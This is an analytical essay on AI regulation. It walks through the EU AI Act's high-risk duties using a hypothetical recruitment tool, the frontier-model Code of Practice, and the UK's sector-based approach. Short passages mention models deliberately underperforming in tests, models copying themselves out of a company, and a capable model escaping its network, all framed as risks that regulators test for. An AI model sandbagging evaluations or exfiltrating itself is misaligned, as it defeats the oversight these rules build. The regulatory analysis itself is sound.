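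Other proposals use criteria based on the company. California's revenue test spares universities and small firms, which would struggle most with the paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a model far above 10²⁶ FLOP and still avoid the heaviest duties. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover as it implements its law.

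A bill in Michigan would instead set thresholds by spending, covering developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had DeepSeek-R1 in mind. That model's reported cost of $6 million seems to have left out much of the earlier work. A spending test would cover a large developer that distils its own models, but not a small rival that distils somebody else's.

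The number of users is another possible measure. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission can take this into account when it designates models. A fault in a widely used model can affect many people even if the model is not especially capable. But the number is known only after release, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may never know it. A threshold based on user numbers would also exclude a model that a few people use to do great harm.

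The UK has set no legal threshold of these kinds. Ansari describes the UK's frontier AI regime as emerging and non-statutory. AISI and developers can therefore agree to test a small model that looks dangerous without first showing that it exceeds a threshold, but no British law specifies when a model is large enough to need testing.

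## What a high-risk system must pass before it is sold in the EU

Compute thresholds apply to models, while the heaviest duties for AI systems come with the high-risk tier. Suppose a small company called Rowan makes Finch, a recruitment tool that reads a job description and CVs, scores each applicant and gives the recruiter a shortlist. Rowan built Finch on Alder's language model and hopes to sell it to the bank and to a city council. Finch is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment tools.

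From 2 December 2027, Rowan must show that Finch meets Articles 8 to 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) before selling it. Article 8 ties the requirements to a system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so accuracy that is good enough for ranking CVs may be too low for controlling a power grid.

### Risk management

Rowan's first task is to set up a risk management process and maintain it for as long as Finch is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, Rowan has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when recruiters use Finch as intended. Finch might rank women lower because most past hires were men, or misread the CVs of people who trained abroad. Rowan then has to evaluate these risks, including those that arise if recruiters misuse Finch in foreseeable ways, such as rejecting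 everyone below tenth place without opening their CVs. After release, Rowan has to repeat both steps with data on how Finch performs.

Rowan must remove or reduce risks through design where technically feasible, for example by hiding applicants' names from the model. It then adds controls for the remaining risks and gives recruiters information and, where appropriate, training. It must also consider whether Finch is likely to harm under-18s or other vulnerable groups. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so Rowan doesn't have to act if the bank's managers prefer to hire people who went to their old school.

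Before releasing Finch, Rowan must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that Rowan set beforehand. Suppose Rowan runs Finch on CVs from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, and Finch shortlists 200 of the men and 170 of the women. The women's rate is 85% of the men's, so Finch passes if Rowan's threshold was 80% and fails if it was 90%. Article 9 requires the threshold to suit Finch's purpose but gives no number.

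### Data, documents and logs

Article 10 covers the data used to train and test a system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also check for biases that could lead to discrimination. To find out whether Finch ranks ethnic minorities lower, Rowan may need to know applicants' ethnic origin, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 10 allows this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Rowan must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it after correcting the bias.

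If a provider builds a system without training a model, these rules apply only to the system's test data. It isn't obvious whether Finch qualifies for this exception, since Rowan didn't train a model, but Alder trained the one inside Finch.

Rowan also has to write technical documentation, whose minimum contents are in Annex IV. They include:

- what Finch is for and how it works
- how Rowan developed it and what data it used
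- its test results, including accuracy for particular groups of people
- its known limitations and the risk management process
- the standards Rowan followed
- a plan for monitoring Finch after release

Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up.

Finch must also record events automatically while it runs. If a rejected applicant complains, the logs should help an investigator find out which version of Finch produced the ranking and when. Rowan and its customers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

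### Oversight, accuracy and quality management

Under Article 14, Rowan must design Finch so that people can oversee it effectively. A recruiter has to be able to understand Finch's limits, interpret its scores, and ignore or override them. The recruiter should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output. Rowan can build in some safeguards, such as showing which parts of a CV affected the score, and leave others to its customers, but it cannot make a busy recruiter read the lowest-ranked CVs.

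Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Rowan must state Finch's accuracy in the instructions. Accuracy is hard to define for a hiring tool. Rowan could measure how often Finch agrees with experienced recruiters, but that would count copying their prejudices as accuracy. Comparing Finch's scores with later job performance would avoid this, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

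Article 17 requires Rowan to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reporting and record-keeping, with named people responsible for them. The procedures can be simpler in a small company, but they must still ensure that Finch complies.

### Relying on another company's model

Rowan is responsible for Finch's compliance, but Alder knows far more about the model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this problem with developers and compliance staff at an Italian bank. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist for a recruitment tool that uses another company's model without further training. The model extracts information from CVs, compares applicants with the job and scores them. A human makes the final decision.

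They found that a company in Rowan's position may struggle, both before and after release, to get the technical information it needs to show compliance. Its customers then find it harder to oversee the tool, and applicants bear the consequences. The study applies the checklist to a simplified example, so it shows where evidence could be missing but not how often that happens. Rowan could avoid some of the problem by matching keywords instead of using a language model. Punzi and colleagues describe such methods as comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning.

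The Act partly addresses this by requiring Rowan and Alder to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that Rowan needs. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council also set out what a provider must do for a customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. If the bank adapted Wren to assess loan applicants, Alder would have to supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. But Alder would have none of these duties if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn Wren into a high-risk system, and cautious developers will probably include this restriction in every contract.

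### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Rowan now has to put Finch through a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page and the July amendment give these rules on who does it:

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
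| Any other high-risk biometric system | A notified body |
| System in one of the other seven areas of Annex III, such as Finch | The provider |
| System in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Depends on the safety law for that product |

Rowan therefore assesses Finch itself, using the procedure in Annex VI. Rowan checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that Finch's development and planned monitoring match that documentation. No outsider sees the results unless an authority asks for them.

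Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and documentation. It can access the training and test data, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate and later audits the provider. When the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority does this work instead of a private body.

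Some manufacturers of regulated products can skip the outside check by following harmonised standards. If they add high-risk AI to a product, they keep this option only if they also follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. A medical device that also has a use listed in Annex III follows the procedure for medical devices.

Most listed systems thus go on sale without an independent check. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that lawmakers decided against having a public authority evaluate and authorise them. According to the recitals, lawmakers wanted to limit outside assessment, at least at first, because existing certifiers' experience lies in product safety. That concern about capacity is reasonable, but the limit leaves the least independent assessment for harms such as discrimination, which a company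 may have little commercial reason to look for.

The Commission can require assessment by notified bodies in the other seven areas without new legislation. It has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies to carry out the assessments.

Rowan must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies Finch. If Finch keeps learning after release, changes that Rowan planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Replacing Alder's model with a newer one might well count, and developers release new models several times a year.

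### Declaration, CE marking and registration

Once Finch has passed, Rowan signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years. It adds the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies Finch digitally, and registers itself and Finch in the EU database. Rowan can then start selling Finch.

If Rowan wants help from officials before this point, it can apply to a regulatory sandbox, where a company develops and tests a product under an authority's supervision. Each member state must have one running by 2 August 2027. But Ahern notes that taking part doesn't create a presumption that the company's system complies, which may make a sandbox less attractive than following a standard.

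### The deployer's assessment

Some customers must carry out their own assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this fundamental rights impact assessment is compulsory for public bodies and for private companies that provide public services, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of such services. The assessment is also compulsory for any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

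The city council would therefore have to carry out an assessment for Finch, but the bank probably would not, because hiring its own staff is neither a public service nor a credit decision. The bank would have to carry one out if it used a high-risk system to decide who gets a loan. Two applicants ranked by the same software can therefore have different protection depending on where they apply.

The council has to describe:

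- how it will use Finch in its hiring process
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people Finch is likely to affect
- the specific risks to those groups
- how staff will oversee Finch
- what the council will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The council draws on Rowan's instructions for much of this, so gaps in what Alder told Rowan can carry over into its assessment. The council can reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, or refer to the one it did under data protection law. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but doesn't have to wait for a reply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, has to draw up the form the council uses.

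*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so member states could impose stricter checks on public bodies. It contrasts this with providers' duties, which are the same throughout the EU so that products can circulate freely. If this reading is right, a government that distrusts Rowan's self-assessment could still make its city councils examine Finch more closely.

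### Who supervises the system

After release, a national market surveillance authority supervises Finch. If Alder had built Finch on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it instead. In July, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office is also responsible for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems based on a provider's own model, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise customers such as the bank, regardless of who made the system.

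The AI Office can demand information, order a company to give it access to a system, enter business premises and fine a company that breaks the rules. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

The AI Office's new role before release is small. The Commission becomes responsible for outside assessments of systems that the AI Office supervises, and must delegate the work to notified bodies. Providers assess most listed systems themselves, and the AI Office's responsibility for providers' own models excludes regulated products, so this change will mainly affect biometric systems. Alder's version of Finch would still go on sale after a self-assessment. The amendment also promises the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

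### Harmonised standards

Rowan can't easily tell what counts as "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such phrases into steps a company can take and an auditor can check. A standard might specify how to select test CVs, which error rates to calculate for each group and what records to keep. If Rowan follows it, authorities must presume that Finch meets the requirements the standard covers. Rowan may choose another method, but must then show that it works.

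CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these standards through a joint committee. They send a draft to their national members for comment, a stage called the enquiry, and normally hold a formal vote on the revised text. The European Commission then checks whether the published standard matches the law. The presumption applies only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

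Work on the standards has run late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure to let drafts skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version. This saves time, but the first companies to use a standard may have to follow a text with known faults.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the furthest along. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records the end of a formal vote in June, so the shortcut of skipping that vote apparently wasn't used. The same entry lists the standard as not harmonised under the Act, so following it did not yet create a presumption of compliance. The risk management standard was at an earlier stage. A draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management*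 (2026), went out for enquiry in May.

The designation of notified bodies has also been delayed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament briefing from March, lists these delays among the main problems that companies and authorities reported. The July amendment lets organisations that already certify other products submit a single application to cover both those products and AI. Some of them can also check AI in those products before they have the new designation, but must apply for it by 28 January 2028.

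Notified bodies must also specify which technologies they can assess. Generative AI and image processing, for example, have separate codes, so a body that can check X-ray software won't automatically be allowed to assess a system built on a language model.

The missing standards affect biometric providers most directly, because they have to use a notified body until they can follow harmonised standards or common specifications. Rowan can assess Finch itself even without standards, but it has fewer criteria to check Finch against.

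### The postponement

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and applying the rules anyway would have raised costs unnecessarily.

According to Niestadt, the Commission had proposed that the duties for listed uses start six months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and the duties for products twelve months after, with the present dates as final deadlines. Telecoms companies wanted a year after the standards were in place, while a technology industry association asked for fixed dates. The fixed dates that were adopted are easier to plan for, but the rules will now start even if the standards are late again.

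Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the July changes were mostly cosmetic because they only delayed those demands. The second point is largely right, because Parliament and the Council left the requirements themselves in place, though they did simplify some paperwork for small companies.

The delay also has a lasting effect on which systems need an assessment. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. If Rowan lawfully sells its first copy of Finch in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The postponement gave companies 16 more months to put listed systems on the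 market under the old rules. Its effect depends on how often they redesign their products, and few AI companies go long without changing a product.

### What compliance costs

According to Niestadt, the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance and paperwork would cost companies at most €10,000. In 2025 the Commission acknowledged that several of its original cost estimates could be too low. Niestadt gives neither the calculation behind the €10,000 nor a revised figure.

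That estimate does look low for a company starting from nothing. If a specialist costs Rowan €500 a day, €10,000 pays for 20 days' work. In that time Rowan would have to set up risk management and quality procedures, test Finch for bias, build the logging and write the documentation. A company that already does most of this would have much less left to do, so the cost of the law depends heavily on what a company would have done without it.

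The Commission also estimated that its proposed amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Relaxing a duty to train staff about AI accounted for €222.75 million of that. Starting the high-risk rules later accounted for €68 million to €204 million, but that saving would last only as long as the delay. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment of the proposal because it considered the changes technical. Parliament and the Council then altered the proposal, so these estimates don't exactly match the final law.

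### How much risk is acceptable

Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after Rowan has taken precautions "is judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't define "acceptable", and for a system like Finch the provider makes the first judgement. Rowan could decide that it is acceptable for women to reach the shortlist at 85% of the men's rate, write down its reasons and start selling Finch.

In *Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box**, this is the central gap in AI regulation.

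In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. Under one proposal for AI, a public authority would similarly set an acceptable failure rate and specify the conditions in which a system must meet it. A statistical test would then estimate an upper limit on the system's real failure rate, without access to the model's internals.

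For Finch, the test might take a CV, make small random changes that should not matter, and estimate how often the applicant drops off the shortlist. Repeating this for many CVs gives an average. The method uses a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to work out how far that average could be from the true one. To be 95% sure of an average within one percentage point, Rowan would need this many randomly chosen CVs:

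ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

That is feasible for software, but the method has limits. Its estimates came within 1% of exact calculations on networks of about 300 neurons, which are tiny compared with a language model. It also assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution, which Levy and Perl say can fail for language models given text with random typing errors. Even a perfect result would show only that Finch is consistent, so a tool that always ranks women lower would pass.

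*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* instead relies on harmonised standards, proportionality and further official guidance to determine how much risk may remain. There is a good case for this approach, because no single number could suit a CV ranker, a medical device and a border-control system. The aviation example also supports it, since its failure rates come from technical guidelines that experts refined over decades.

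But how much unequal treatment job applicants should tolerate is a political choice, of the kind that Fry argues better data cannot settle. If standards bodies make that choice, it matters who takes part and whether outsiders can follow the discussion. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. Standards could also specify how to measure a disparity but let each provider choose the limit, in which case Rowan would keep setting its own.

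## What the EU requires before a frontier model is released

Rowan has until December 2027 to prepare Finch, but the duties on Alder, which trained the model inside Finch, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The legal duties

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, Alder must document how it trained and tested its model, including the test results, and show the documentation to the authorities on request. It must also tell companies such as Rowan enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to meet their own duties. Finally, it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

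Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its AI Act site, adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
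- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

Article 55 specifies no tests, pass marks or dates. Under Recital 114 of the Act, providers should evaluate a model, particularly before its first release, but most of the detail is in the Code of Practice.

Alder's obligations are less clear for a model it uses only internally. Article 55 covers risks from development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before release. The code's rule on unacceptable risks goes further, covering the development and internal use of a model as well as its sale.

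### The safety framework

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. The first is to write a safety framework explaining how Alder will assess and reduce systemic risk in its models. The framework defines tiers of dangerous capability and the safeguards Alder would need at each one. Alder must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and state whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework that companies can copy freely.

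Alder must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five working days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the AI Office may see the framework only a week before release. Alder must review the framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it.

The framework also states who is responsible for each part of this work. The head of research can be in charge of managing a model's risks, but the code recommends that another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitor how well those risks are managed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives providers a checklist for dividing up these roles.

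### Identifying the risks

Alder must always examine four named risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident with such materials much easier to cause, or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** somebody uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

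It must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes this arrangement as a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights. It points out that those rights barely feature in the four named risks, except under manipulation. Alder must always analyse whether its model could help somebody make a nerve agent. Alder must also consider discrimination, but could conclude that this risk isn't systemic because much weaker models also discriminate.

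The code also lists possible sources of risk, including some that matter most for AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites learning new tasks and colluding with other AI systems as examples.

Alder then writes scenarios for each risk it has identified. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a criminal gang that uses the model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom.

### Analysing the risks

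For each risk, Alder gathers background information, such as past incidents and the abilities of competing models. It tests its own model, works out the steps that could lead to harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity.

A careless test can make a model look safer than it is. Alder's testers must therefore put at least as much skill into drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would, for example by giving it hacking tools or training it further. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They need suitable access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most risks and methods.

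Alder can express its estimates as numbers, such as ranges for probability and for damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate". Allowing words is sensible when nobody knows how often an attack would happen, but one company may call a risk "moderate" when another would call the same risk "critical".

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Alder decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must set measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Alder could, for example, define its second cyber tier as breaking into simulated company networks in 50% of attempts.

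It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing, and users may get round safeguards. With a margin of ten percentage points, Alder would treat a model as having reached the second tier at 40%. The code requires an appropriate margin but doesn't specify its size.

A model that reaches a higher tier can still go on sale if Alder can justify why its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. These safeguards might include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, or giving access only to customers Alder has checked. If the risk is still unacceptable, Alder must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

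Alder must protect the model from theft by insiders and outside groups, because a thief could remove the filters. The code describes the outside groups as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out of the company. These security requirements don't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

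### Outside evaluators

Alder must also have qualified, independent outsiders test the model for each systemic risk, and give them adequate access, information and time. Their findings don't bind Alder, but it must tell the AI Office whether and how they affected its decision.

The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one with regard to a particular risk. The new model qualifies only if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Alder must also have no reason to foresee a materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous.

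The earlier model must normally have been through the full assessment. However, a model released before the code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the comparison if Alder knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip outside testing of a weaker model by comparing it with an older one that nobody assessed under the code. This exception should rarely help a developer whose new model is more capable than anything it had in 2025.

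The second exception applies if Alder searches early for outside evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and finds none suitable. It can then go ahead without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, Alder must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Alder normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days.

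### The model report

Alder puts its evidence in a model report, which the AI Office must have by the time the model goes on the market. Alder explains there why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

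If the AI Office considers Alder to be acting in good faith, Alder can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late. It must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for release and any developments that change the wider risks, such as a new training technique. Even with the extra time for the report, Alder must finish the assessment itself before release.

For its most capable models, Alder normally has to update the report every six months. It must also report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm:

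| What the model was involved in | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | Within 5 days |
| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

The reporting period starts when Alder learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

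### A model with better cyber skills

Suppose Alder plans to release a new model on Monday 1 March 2027. The model breaks into 24 of 50 simulated networks (48%), up from 6 for Alder's previous model. This is below the 50% that defines Alder's second cyber tier but above the 40% at which its safety margin applies. Alder must therefore treat the model as having reached the second tier, and its framework must include a third tier.

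The new model clearly doesn't qualify as similarly safe for cyber offence, so Alder needs outside evaluators for that risk. Alder may be able to skip outside evaluation for chemical and biological weapons if the model's scores on biology and chemistry tests haven't risen. Loss of control would be harder to exempt, because a model that is better at breaking into networks may also be better at escaping the network it runs on.

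If Alder has no evaluator lined up and testing takes 20 working days, its latest dates are roughly these:

| Date | What Alder must do |
|---|---|
| 4 January | Open a public call for outside cyber evaluators |
| 1 February | Start the evaluations |
| 15 February | Finalise the framework, including the third cyber tier |
| 22 February | Give the AI Office the framework |
| 1 March | Have the assessment finished and the safeguards working, and submit the model report |
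| 22 March | Submit the full report, if the AI Office allowed a delay |

This schedule is unrealistic because it leaves no time to fix anything the evaluators find. If they got the model to attack a network despite its training to refuse, Alder would have to improve the safeguard and repeat the relevant tests before releasing the model.

In its 1 March report, Alder would have to compare the cyber risk with and without safeguards and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable at the second tier. It would have to explain how the new model differs from the old one, why it chose its evaluators, and why it used no evaluators for any exempt risk. It would also need up-to-date documents for Rowan and its other customers.

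Alder would face much of the same work if it gave the old model new tools that raised its score to 48%. It would have to complete a new assessment and update the report before offering those tools to customers.

### The code's legal position

Alder can choose whether to sign the code, but Articles 53 and 55 apply either way. Most of the relevant providers have signed, though xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

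The Act gives a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised standards, although *Regulating AI Agents* describes compliance with the code as creating one too. Until such a standard exists, the Act lets providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but Samwald and colleagues state that following the code isn't conclusive evidence. If Alder followed every step and the AI Office still thought its cyber safeguards inadequate, Alder couldn't settle the dispute by pointing out that it had signed the code.

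If Alder didn't sign, it would have to show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission says non-signatories should submit reports on how they intend to comply. Alder could use a different risk assessment method, or perhaps different deadlines, but would have to persuade the Commission that its approach met the same legal duties.

### What the AI Office can do

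Alder needs no approval before release and doesn't have to wait for comments on its framework or report. But the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office's first choice is informal technical discussions with providers. It can use its formal powers if those discussions aren't enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

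The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information it receives isn't enough to judge whether Alder has complied. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office must first consult the board of member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

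Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand the model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and as much access as Alder's own employees have. It can also make Alder switch off logging, so that Alder can't see which tests the evaluators run and prepare for them next time.

*Article 93* of the Act lets the European Commission ask Alder to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also ask Alder to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. A spokesperson said in September 2026 that the Commission would use recalls "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

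Article 93 lets the Commission request that providers take measures to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which covers representatives of non-EU providers. Oddly, it doesn't mention Article 55, which requires the risk assessment. The Commission could still fine a provider for a poor assessment or restrict its model, but Article 93 gives it no equally direct power to request a better one.

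Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. Because the model report may not arrive until release day, using this power before Alder's launch would require the Commission to rely on information from the framework, its discussions with Alder or its own requests.

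### Who should set the thresholds

The main argument for letting providers set their own thresholds is that they know their models best. Alder has watched its model attempt thousands of tasks, while officials may have read only a summary. Tests also go out of date. A 50% success rate against simulated networks might be alarming one year and unimportant two years later, if most companies have much better defences by then. Alder can revise a tier in weeks, whereas lawmakers could take years to change a number in the Act. There is also no agreed number that they could have put in the Act.

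The main argument against letting Alder set its own risk threshold is that it can lose only what it is worth, so it would accept far too much risk if it considered only its own losses. Competition makes this worse, because a rival with a looser threshold can release sooner and spend less on safeguards.

Alder could also move a threshold that its new model was about to cross. It would have to explain the change in writing and give the AI Office the new framework within five working days, so changing the threshold quietly would be difficult but possible.

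The code requires frameworks to be "state of the art", and the AI Office can object that one isn't. This should help against a company whose thresholds are much looser than its competitors'. It would help less if the whole industry relaxed its standards, because the code defines best practice as what providers themselves accept, and the state of the art as going beyond that. The law gives the AI Office little else to rely on. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty.

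Checking each company's reasoning also takes more work than checking a common number. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

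The case for letting providers set their own thresholds is strongest for technical questions, such as which simulated networks to use and how to score a partial success. It is much weaker for deciding what chance of a major cyberattack the public should accept. The EU could treat these questions differently without rewriting the Act, because signatories to the code have agreed to interpret it in line with AI Office guidance. For example, the AI Office could describe a level of cyber capability at which it expects every provider to have certain safeguards, and leave providers free to set stricter limits.

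## How the UK relies on sector regulators and voluntary testing

No British law requires Alder to test a new model for dangerous capabilities before release, or to report the results of any tests to the government. If a hospital or a carmaker builds a product on the model, the existing rules for medical devices or vehicles apply to that product. Government scientists may have tested the model itself, but only if Alder let them.

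### Five principles and no new statute

The Conservative government of the time set out this approach in March 2023, in a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and get a remedy

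The white paper created no AI regulator. Ministers expected each existing regulator to interpret the principles for its own field, reasoning that a financial regulator would understand lending software better than a general AI authority would. They also worried that a statute written in 2023 would soon be out of date. They considered giving regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles, but postponed it. *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by MPs on the Science and Technology Committee, urged the government to introduce a tightly focused AI bill that autumn. The government did not do so. In February 2024 it confirmed its original approach and offered regulators £10 million to build their expertise.

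The principles give regulators no new powers, so a principle is only advice where no regulator already has a suitable power. The fairness principle has legal force because equality law bans discrimination and data protection law requires organisations to use personal data fairly. In February 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, listed both laws among the rules that already apply to AI, along with competition and online safety law.

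This arrangement suits AI systems better than AI models. One regulator can examine a tool that reads X-rays and another a tool that prices insurance, but neither is responsible for the language model inside both. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses pre-market testing by regulators among the problems with existing protections, and calls the regulatory landscape fragmented.

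### Where British law requires an assessment

Some AI products do need an assessment before anyone uses them, under laws that cover a particular product or activity.

Software with a medical purpose, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans, is a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Its maker must show that it is safe and performs as intended. Makers of the lowest-risk devices mostly check their own work. For riskier devices, an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, must examine the evidence. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency supervises the system and can order unsafe devices off the market. As with the EU's list of high-risk uses, whether software falls under these rules depends largely on the purpose its maker declares. A general chatbot that answers questions about chest pain is not normally a medical device if its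 developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment.

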